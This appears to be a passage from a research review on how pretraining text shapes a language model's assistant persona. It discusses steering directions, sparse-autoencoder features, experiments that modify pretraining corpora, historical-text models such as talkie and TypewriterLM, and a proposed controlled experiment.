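A positive c should make the text more polite, and a negative c less polite. Such a result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing the activity changes the text. But any large enough change can affect the output. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 random directions in a small Gemma chat model and found that 86 had a consistent effect of some kind. None made the model's characters behave more like an assistant, so a random direction is unlikely to produce that effect.

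### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a chatbot's default character from the other characters it can play. They started with the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. With a language model's help, they listed 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer and ghost. They wrote five instructions for each role, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently.
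2. Each model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also answered the questions as itself.
3. A judge model discarded answers that did not fit the role. The researchers averaged the network's activity over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
4. They subtracted the average vector of the fully played roles from the average for the default Assistant. The result is the *Assistant Axis*.

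They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the middle layer of each model, the main component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. So the biggest difference among the roles was roughly how much they resembled the Assistant, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

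Steering along the axis changed how the tuned models described themselves. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a malicious role.

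### The same direction in base models

To test whether the axis existed before tuning, Lu and colleagues took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. Because base models do not reliably take turns, the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength, and a Claude model sorted the completions into categories.

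Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers with supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful and harmless human characters in the base model, and that tuning adds other associations, such as being an AI.

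This shows that the direction has a meaning in the base model, but not that the base model uses it by default. The researchers had to find the direction in another network and add it to the base model. A base model could represent a helpful consultant and still follow a request for a recipe with another request. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) notes, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model showed no sign of the Assistant's preference for harmless tasks in the coin-flip experiment.

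The test may also understate the influence of chatbots. The categories for jobs and purposes included therapists, coaches and clergy but not AI systems, so any completion with an AI speaker was probably counted as "other". Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 both came out after ChatGPT, and their pretraining text could contain its answers. But the researchers chose the categories after summarising the completions, and would probably have added one for AI systems if AI speakers had been common.

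In a second comparison, Lu and colleagues gave Gemma's base model the answers that its tuned version had written in each role, and repeated the analysis on the base model's activity. The three main components had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the tuned model. The vectors for individual roles were even more similar, at over 0.99, but this may largely reflect activity common to all roles, which the component analysis removes. The base model evidently distinguishes much the same characters when it processes their words. Because it did not write any of those words, this comparison does not show which character it would adopt.

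### When the directions form

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looks for such directions at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. It covers four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Base models do not reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, then had the model continue a scene in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. They compared the model's internal activity with its activity when Alex was described as harmless, using only continuations that a judge model found coherent and in character.

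Directions usable for steering appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different rates. Steering towards evil had close to its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

Directions from early in pretraining still steered the fully tuned model, although the earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to their versions at the end of pretraining. That is still far above chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity near zero. Preference training weakened the effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy without removing it. The results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that its directions for evil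 had almost no effect on the tuned version unless the researchers took them from after 13 trillion tokens of pretraining.

These directions formed long before Olmo 3's developers added instruction data in mid-training, so that data can't be their source. However, none of the four traits is helpfulness, so this is evidence that a base model learns early to represent character, but not necessarily an assistant.

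An earlier study, *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a very different timetable. Steering the CrystalCoder model towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then the effect grew sharply. Steering towards fear also began to work relatively early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust took longer to work and had weaker effects. The model could express anger when prompted well before steering could produce it.

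The two studies used different models and concepts, and their methods differed in ways that could affect the timing. In the OLMo experiments, the researchers computed each direction from text the model wrote in character, and scaled the push to the typical size of the network's activity, which changes a lot during pretraining. In the CrystalCoder experiments, the directions came from short scenarios that the model read, such as someone cutting in front of you in a queue, and the push had the same strength at every stage, which may be too weak at some stages and disruptive at others.

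The CrystalCoder models were also not strictly untuned, because She and colleagues first lightly fine-tuned each one on dialogue. Neither 0.22% nor 68% is therefore a reliable estimate of when a model learns a concept. A model may be able to express a trait when prompted even if researchers cannot steer it towards that trait, so a failure to steer a base model towards acting as an assistant would not show that it was incapable of doing so.

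### What roleplay characters share with the Assistant

An average direction can combine many separate things. To separate them, Danilov and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that expresses the activity at a layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called *features*, and many correspond to recognisable ideas.

The researchers applied this to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a tuned model, in three settings. The model replied to emotional messages as itself, replied to similar messages in one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a talking dog), or wrote stories about characters with emotions. After filtering, 529 features remained across three layers. Only 15 of these features, when strengthened, made other speakers more like the Assistant, for example by offering help or mentioning being an AI.

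Many of these features stayed active in roleplay. One that makes the model acknowledge the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies, whether the speaker was the Assistant, the robot or the dog. A feature for being Gemma, a language model from Google, was active in 11% to 68% of roleplay replies, depending on the role. Most of the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost entirely inactive when the model wrote stories. The main findings also held for Llama-3.1-8B.

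Danilov and colleagues conclude that the Assistant is the model's default voice and that roleplay adds a character to it without replacing it. This complicates the idea that tuning selects one persona from many. If tuning only made the Assistant the most likely character, asking the model to play a dog should largely remove the Assistant, as asking for a story does.

However, the Assistant and the roleplay characters also both reply to a user, which story characters do not. Some of the shared features may therefore represent answering someone rather than a particular speaker. Consistent with this, strengthening features for offering help or reassurance changed the roleplay replies but mostly left story characters unaffected. Comparing a story character who comforts another character with a roleplay character who comforts the user would help separate the two explanations. Repeating the experiment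 on the base model would show which of these features came from pretraining.

### New features may be harder to find

Other comparisons suggest that tuned models reuse most of what they learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues report that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the tuned version of that model. In one study they cite, under 1% of features were specific to the tuned model. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 also appear to share refusal directions with their chat versions. These findings fit the persona selection model.

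Marks and colleagues also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers will find reused features more often, even where tuning has added many new ones. They call this a "streetlight effect", meaning a bias that comes from searching where it is easiest to see.

The methods in these studies could easily produce such a bias. Danilov and colleagues kept only features whose effects a language model could describe consistently, so their filter would have removed anything too unfamiliar to describe. Lu and colleagues could find that the Assistant resembles a consultant or a reviewer only because those roles were on their list. They also doubt that a single direction can capture the Assistant completely, and suspect that some of its traits are in the network's parameters but don't appear in the activity they measured.

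The share of new features is also a poor measure of their importance. According to Marks and colleagues, features specific to tuned models often concern refusal, false information or the chat template. A few such features could greatly change how a model answers, even if they are under 1% of the total.

### What the directions reveal about sources

The characters closest to the Assistant are mostly professionals, who appear in many kinds of text. A therapist may answer questions in an interview or on a forum, but may also appear in a novel, biography or textbook. "My job is to" could easily open the "about me" page of a consultant's website, with no question before it. Reviewers and analysts, who are also close to the Assistant, mainly produce documents. The Assistant Axis therefore fits the format claim no better than it fits the idea that models learn personas from text in general.

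*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* compares different kinds of text more directly. The researchers computed a separate direction for evil from each of three kinds of text (descriptions of Alex, dialogue and narration), then tested each direction on all three. The table shows how much steering raised the evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without steering, the scores were below 2.

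| Source of the direction | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Directions taken from descriptions and narration worked at least as well as those taken from dialogue, even when tested on dialogue. The model apparently represents evil in much the same way across all three kinds of text. This does not show which kind it learned the trait from, because it had trained on all three, and a trait learned from one could carry over to the others.

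The early appearance of these directions does not rule out question-and-answer text as a source either. If Q&A forums and FAQs made up 1.2% of the first 12 billion tokens, the same share as in WebOrganizer's corpus, the model would already have trained on more than 140 million tokens of them.

The Assistant Axis is even less informative about the format claim, because Lu and colleagues had the default Assistant and every other role answer the same 240 questions. Any activity that represents answering a question in general should therefore cancel out in the subtraction, as the second number did in the politeness example, leaving the difference between the Assistant and other speakers who also answer.

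To find a direction for answering, researchers would need a different contrast, such as comparing a base model's activity just before it answers a request with its activity just before it continues a list of requests. They could then measure how active that direction is when the model reads forum threads, interviews, recipes and encyclopedia articles. Activity in forum threads but not in recipes would favour the format claim, while equal activity in both would make the recombination account more plausible. The measurement would show only where the model uses the direction, not which documents taught it.

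## Experiments that change the pretraining text

To test the format claim, researchers would have to pretrain a model without question-and-answer text, tune it lightly, and compare it with an assistant pretrained on the full corpus. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Several experiments come close by adding questions to the corpus, damaging other patterns in it, or restricting it to old books and newspapers.

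### A model pretrained only on Wikipedia

*It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model pretrained only on English Wikipedia, which contains very little dialogue. The training used about 9 billion tokens, repeated 17 times. A second model of the same design was pretrained on 130 billion tokens of educational PDF documents. The researchers tuned both models on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions, and compared them with a third model whose synthetic pretraining text already included instructions and answers.

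Before tuning, neither the Wikipedia model nor the PDF model gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions. After tuning, they still trailed the third model by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. The researchers conclude that synthetic text has advantages beyond its format. This is plausible, because 140,000 examples should be plenty to teach a format, yet both models scored at chance on the knowledge test MMLU.

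The comparison between Wikipedia and the PDFs is more relevant to the format claim. The two models' scores must have been within about one point of each other on the multiple-choice tests and three on the open-ended ones, so Wikipedia, which has almost no dialogue, was not clearly a worse starting point. But educational PDFs probably contain little dialogue too, and no model in the comparison was trained on ordinary web pages with forums. The tests also measured correctness rather than helpfulness, and the experiment used too many tuning examples to show whether one model needed a few dozen more than the other.

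### Questions make facts easier to retrieve

A model can learn a fact in pretraining and still be unable to give it as an answer. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in a fixed order. They pretrained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then tested them on questions about the other half.

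| Biographies in pretraining | Questions in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One per person | None | 9.7% |
| One per person | About half of the people | 86.6% |
| Five per person in different words | None | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | None | 70% |
| Five per person in different words and orders | None | 96.6% |

In the second row, questions made up 80% of the pretraining entries and there was no separate tuning stage.

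The model in the first row had learned the answer format. It could recite the biographies, and after full tuning it answered nearly every question about people in the tuning data. But it had not linked the facts in each biography to the person's name. It had learned to predict an employer from everything earlier in the biography, including the birth date and university, whereas a question supplies only the name. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier could identify the employer for only about 2% of people until just before the biography named it. When the model was trained on five varied and reordered biographies per person, the classifier could identify nearly all employers before the biography stated any facts.

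Questions in the pretraining text helped a great deal, but varied restatements helped even more. The web repeats many facts in different words, so a large model may be able to retrieve them without having trained on questions about them. Removing question-and-answer text from a corpus can also remove facts, which makes the results easy to misread. If a fact appears mainly in forum answers, a model trained on the filtered corpus may be unable to give it even though it has learned how to answer questions.

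Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tried something similar with Llama 2 and Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. Llama-2-7B trained the standard way, on the articles first and then on questions about some of the films, answered 30.3% of questions about the remaining films correctly. It answered 48.1% correctly when it was trained first on the training questions, then on questions and articles together, and last on the articles about the remaining films. A simpler version of this method raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 46.4% to 62.7%.

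The order of questions and articles seems to matter. In one comparison, a model that went through the same material three times scored 38.2% when the repeated questions came before their articles and 27.2% when they came after. Questions about other subjects also helped, but less. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model that has practised answering questions stores new facts in a form it can recall when asked.

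Even with the standard method, Llama 2 did much better than Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on one biography per person. Jiang and colleagues think this is probably because Llama 2's pretraining text contained question-and-answer data as well as ordinary documents. This is a version of the format claim, but they did not test it. The table above suggests another explanation. Llama 2's pretraining text also contained many facts in varied wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that including varied biographies of some people improved answers about others who had only one.

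Jiang and colleagues mention in a footnote that Llama 2 had trouble keeping to the question-and-answer format after several passes over plain articles, so they mixed in 64 question-and-answer pairs to prevent this. Repeated training on articles apparently makes the model more likely to continue a text as an article, and a few dozen distinctive examples are enough to counteract this.

### Damaging the patterns that prompts rely on

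Examples in a prompt can show a base model what to do, but ordinary documents seldom contain lists of solved examples. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* that models learn to use such examples by training on text that contains pairs of phrases with the same template. In a medical abstract, for instance, "Infant mortality in 2013" may appear a few lines after "mortality rates again in 2015".

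They detected such pairs by checking whether practice on one phrase helps a model to predict the other. Let c₁ and c₂ be the openings of the two phrases and x₁ and x₂ their last tokens. A single training step on x₁ after c₁ changes the model's parameters from w to w′. The strength of the pair is then

strength = log p(x₂ | c₂; w′) − log p(x₂ | c₂; w)

Chen and colleagues replaced x₂ in the strongest pairs with a random token, then continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on the damaged text. For comparison, they trained other copies on text with the same number of random replacements in arbitrary places. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the last word of a list. The table shows the three larger models. Prompted scores are percentage points above guessing, and tuned scores are accuracy after training on 128 examples.

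| Model size | Prompted, random damage | Prompted, pairs damaged | Tuned, random damage | Tuned, pairs damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 345 million | 34.9 | 16.7 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| 744 million | 42.6 | 24.3 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 41.2 | 24.0 | 62.1 | 62.4 |

Averaged over all four model sizes, damaging the pairs cut prompted performance by 51.1% relative to undamaged text, while random damage cut it by 1.5%. Performance still fell by 37.9% when the researchers left exact repetitions intact, so repeated phrases don't fully explain the effect. After tuning, however, the choice of which tokens to damage made almost no difference.

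A change to the pretraining text can make prompting much less effective without harming fine-tuning. A model pretrained without dialogue might respond poorly to URIAL's three in-context examples but still become a good assistant after fine-tuning on *LIMA*'s thousand examples. A test of the format claim would therefore have to measure how well the model responds to prompting and how well it performs after fine-tuning.

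Two features of the experiment limit how far this result generalizes. The GPT-2 models had finished ordinary pretraining, so the random tokens made them unlearn a pattern they had learned, which may differ from never learning it. The tasks were also far simpler than answering a stranger's request.

### Adding requests and answers

Removing dialogue is difficult, but adding it is easy. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, converted whole pretraining corpora into requests with answers and trained models on nothing else:

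1. They collected about 18 million queries from search logs, forums and chatbot conversations. A small model turned each into a template by replacing its specific details with blanks.
2. For each document in a corpus, a search system found templates that the document could fill and answer.
3. Another model filled in the blanks and assembled an answer. At least 80% of the answer had to be text copied from the document.
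4. A judge model scored the pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those with at least 4.

This is close to the reverse of removing questions and answers, because most of the wording in the answers stays the same and only its arrangement changes. Patel and colleagues pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on about 300 billion tokens of each kind of text, all derived from the same web corpus. They compared the models without tuning them, and gave the model trained on ordinary pages only the headings "Instruction:" and "Answer:". MixEval is a collection of questions with known answers. The last column gives the win rate against the FineInstructions model on AlpacaEval.

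| Pretraining text | MixEval | MT-Bench-101, out of 10 | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web pages | 24.0% | 3.5 | 36.4% |
| Pages reworded by a language model | 22.8% | 3.6 | 34.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 27.1% | 3.4 | 23.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 | 50% by definition |

The FineInstructions model did best on all three tests. But the model trained on ordinary web pages won more than a third of its comparisons, and Patel and colleagues report that all the models responded to prompts reasonably well. This is good evidence that a small model can answer prompts without tuning. It does not show where that ability came from, since the web pages would have included forums and perhaps some chatbot text.

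The third row fits poorly with a simple version of the format claim. Its text came from the question-and-answer part of Nemotron-CC, a dataset that Olmo 3's developers also used. A model pretrained on this text did better than the ordinary model on questions with known answers but clearly worse on AlpacaEval's everyday requests, even when prompted in the format it had trained on. The questions in the training text, such as "What club does Helen like?", typically follow a document and make sense only with it. Patel and colleagues think that such sets cover too narrow a range of requests. If they are right, the variety of requests in a corpus and the kind of answers given matter more than the amount of text in question-and-answer format.

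Patel and colleagues did not report how the models compare after the same light tuning. Tuning on a thousand examples might have removed most of the ordinary model's disadvantage on AlpacaEval, as the selection and recombination accounts would both predict. A judge model had also filtered the FineInstructions text for quality, but not the ordinary pages.

Tuning can also favour one of several formats that researchers deliberately put into the corpus. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on general mathematical text and varying proportions of several question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning then amplified one kind of output, while the others largely disappeared. This is unusually direct support for the selection claim because the researchers knew exactly what the corpus contained. The experiment does not show what would happen to a model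 whose corpus contained none of the formats.

The content of pretraining text matters as well as its format. Tice and colleagues (2026) varied how much the pretraining text discussed the behaviour of AI systems, and found that this affected the model's behaviour even after tuning. Such text could be an essay or a news report with no dialogue. An assistant's character may therefore come partly from descriptions of assistants, regardless of where it learned to take turns.

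### Models trained on old text

Several groups have pretrained models only on text from before a certain year, mainly to study history or to test whether a model can predict later events. These models are also a natural experiment on the format claim, because their training text predates web forums, FAQ pages and chatbot transcripts.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest of the English models they know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine and colleagues turned it into a conversation partner in three stages:

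1. They extracted pairs of requests and responses from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias, and tuned the model on them.
2. They used preference training. Talkie wrote responses to synthetic prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and training made the preferred ones more likely. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
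3. They tuned it again on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, to smooth out remaining faults.

The resulting model, talkie, converses without having trained on the web. However, the rating of 2.0 presumably describes talkie after it had trained only on the old manuals, which suggests that this stage alone produced a poor assistant. Most of what users notice may come from the two stages that involved Claude. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that using a modern judge inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period, and a smaller version of talkie came out of that stage "speaking in listicles".

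The second stage fits the selection claim better than it may seem to, because Claude could only choose among responses that talkie produced. Each step therefore strengthened something the model could already do. Over many steps, though, this can produce responses that the original model would almost never have written.

Talkie's base model also provides a little evidence for recombination. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text some examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked for new functions. The models solved a few of the easiest problems. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Its corpus should have contained no Python, so it must have combined more general abilities with the examples in the prompt. All the correct solutions were single lines or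 small edits to the examples, so they required much less recombination than assembling an assistant from recipes and encyclopedias would.

### An assistant with answers from before 1914

The training of a second historical model, TypewriterLM, relied much less on modern chatbots. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained this 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They then built their own version of the *LIMA* data, with 1,000 single exchanges and 30 longer conversations.

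Every answer in the single exchanges had to come from an old document. It could use only words from the source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote requests to fit the answers, and a language model helped choose the best candidates. Modern models therefore influenced the questions and the selection of answers, but supplied almost none of the answers' vocabulary.

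TypewriterLM answers questions after this tuning. Asked what "coach" means, it described a horse-drawn vehicle for passengers. Asked about "wheel", it described "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive". Both answers fit the question and read like entries in an old dictionary.

Luo and colleagues also compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model trained on text up to 1900. Its developer had tuned it on answers that a modern language model wrote freely. On 376 AlpacaEval requests that someone in the period could plausibly have answered, TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons. A version of TypewriterLM tuned on 287,860 pairs, again with answers from old documents, won 42.0%. As in *LIMA*, tuning on far more data of the same kind did not improve the judge's assessment of the answers.

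Additional data seems to have helped more with following precise instructions. On 263 prompts from IFEval, the version trained on 1,030 examples scored significantly worse than talkie on all four measures, while the version trained on 287,860 pairs scored significantly worse on only one. Models trained on the modern web show the same division between general manner and exact compliance.

A win rate of 46.5% is not a very informative measure of absolute quality, because GPT-1900 is a weak opponent with less than half as many parameters as TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues did not compare TypewriterLM with a web-trained model tuned on the same examples, so their results do not show how much a modern corpus would have helped.

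They did test historical models on events from before the models' cutoff dates. The question described an event and asked for its year and an explanation. The strict measure required the correct year and some accurate information beyond the description, while the relaxed measure required only the additional information.

| Model | Strict | Relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% |
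| Talkie, tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 pairs | 6.2% | 20.3% |

TypewriterLM could hardly have learned about hundreds of events from a thousand examples, so most of the rise from 6.1% to 20.5% probably comes from knowledge that the base model had but did not express in its answers. Tuning also draws out existing knowledge in web-trained models. Talkie's much larger gain is harder to interpret because its tuning data included encyclopedias, which may have taught it some new facts or reinforced ones it already had.

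### Old books contain dialogue too

A direct test mainly requires a corpus without questions and answers, and the historical models were not trained on one. Luo and colleagues deliberately included 193 million tokens of British parliamentary debates, 39 million tokens of proceedings from London's central criminal court, and a small collection of dialogues, which together make up about 0.4% of the corpus. Nearly all the rest is books, which would include novels, plays and catechisms. Catechisms teach religious doctrine through fixed questions and answers, in a layout much like an FAQ. Talkie's newspapers and periodicals probably also contained interviews and replies to readers' letters.

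Luo and colleagues found conversations in this material to use for tuning. Of their 30 longer examples, 15 come from catechisms and literary exchanges by writers such as Lucian and Dickens. The other 15 come from parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864 and use the original speeches as the assistant's replies.

Later text has also leaked into these corpora. Talkie has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, and Luo and colleagues traced this to a serial that their filter had dated to 1882, the year of its first volume. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a Chinese model meant to be trained only on text up to 1424, whose author later found eighteenth-century editorial text in 19% of the training documents. The leaks that researchers have traced come from printed works such as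 government reports, not forum threads, so they are unlikely to explain why the models can converse.

Talkie and TypewriterLM are therefore evidence against the narrowest form of the format claim, that models need web forums and FAQs to become assistants, but not against the broader form, that any sort of question and answer will do. By the simple arithmetic, a format that makes up 0.4% of the corpus needs only one or two more tuning examples than one that makes up 2%.

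Other historical models add little on this point. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on pre-1918 text, which only continue text. It also lists Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a version of talkie comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but the October survey of historical models in *Lüshi-1840* mentions only the April version.

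### Talkie's modern twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, using the same architecture and amount of computation but text from FineWeb, a corpus of web pages. The base models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

They have not reported tuning the twin into an assistant. The project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, talkie-lm, lists the twin only as a base model. Since both base models are public, other researchers could tune each on the same few examples and record how many each needs before it answers well. This would take the fewest resources of any available test of whether web text makes a model easier to turn into an assistant.

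If talkie needed more examples, the missing forums would be only one possible reason. Another is the quality of its training text. Software transcribed talkie's corpus from scanned pages, and Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions learn only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. A third possible reason is that talkie knows less about what modern users ask.

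The third is the wording of the requests. Luo and colleagues took 2,048 items about everyday activities from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation, and rewrote them in older prose. With the new wording, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The twins would need to be tested with requests in both styles.

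If talkie needed no more examples than its twin, the result would be easier to interpret. It would suggest that web forums add little to what older kinds of text already provide.

### Designing a decisive test

A better test would use modern text and change only the dialogue. The corpus should end before ChatGPT's release, and researchers would have to mark questions and replies inside each page, because page labels miss many of them. They could then pretrain the same model on several versions of the corpus:

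| Version | Change to the text | What a worse assistant would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | None | Baseline for comparison |
| Rewriting control | Random non-dialogue passages become plain prose with the same facts | Rewriting itself does harm |
| No questions and answers | Each question and answer becomes plain prose, but other dialogue stays | Question-and-answer formats matter |
| No dialogue | Every exchange between speakers becomes plain prose | Conversation in general matters |
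| No headed explanations | Recipes, tutorials and articles lose the headings that name their subject | Recombination from other text matters |

Rewriting keeps information that deletion would lose. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that the rewritten text should also repeat facts as often and in as many ways as the original. The rewriting control is necessary because a language model would have to do the rewriting and might leave traces of an assistant's style in the text. If the model trained without headings needed more tuning and the one trained without dialogue did not, recombination would be the better explanation.

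The amount of tuning matters as much as the corpus. Suppose that a filter removes 99.9% of the dialogue, that this reduces the helper's weight from 2% to 0.002%, and that each tuning example is three times likelier under the helper. With the same illustrative discount for later examples (α = 0.5), the helper becomes more likely than not after 13 examples in the full model and after 97 in the filtered one. If the filter misses 1% of the dialogue instead of 0.1%, the filtered model needs only 60. The difference between the models would be obvious after 30 examples and might have vanished after 1,000. Researchers should therefore tune each model on sets of about 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples, and estimate how much dialogue the filter missed.

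Response tuning would suit this test because ordinary tuning pairs could themselves teach the model to link requests with answers. The researchers should also prompt each base model with sample conversations, because Chen and colleagues found that damage to the corpus can affect prompting without affecting tuning.

Researchers should separately score whether a reply does what the request asks, whether the reply stops, whether the model handles a second question, and whether the model can write something on request, such as an email. Before tuning, they could run a harder version of Hewitt and colleagues' ranking test, in which the replies to be ranked are a recipe and a history of the same dish. A separate factual test would show whether rewriting the pretraining text had lost information.

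The models need to be large enough to answer questions at all. Patel and colleagues' 1.8-billion-parameter models could do so after training on 300 billion tokens. Pretraining one such model takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is about 2,300 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. Five versions of the corpus with three runs each would take about 34,000 chip-hours, which a large laboratory could easily supply. Marking and rewriting the dialogue could be harder. If dialogue makes up 12% of the corpus, as in WebOrganizer's count, the laboratory would have to rewrite 36 billion tokens before adding the control passages.

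Machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose what it learned from chosen documents, would take less compute than pretraining a new model. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to study how pretraining data affects scores on standard tests. Unlearning forum threads could show whether an existing base model still relies on them to answer questions. But it could also damage abilities the model learned from other text, and it would not show whether a model pretrained without forum threads would learn to answer in some other way.
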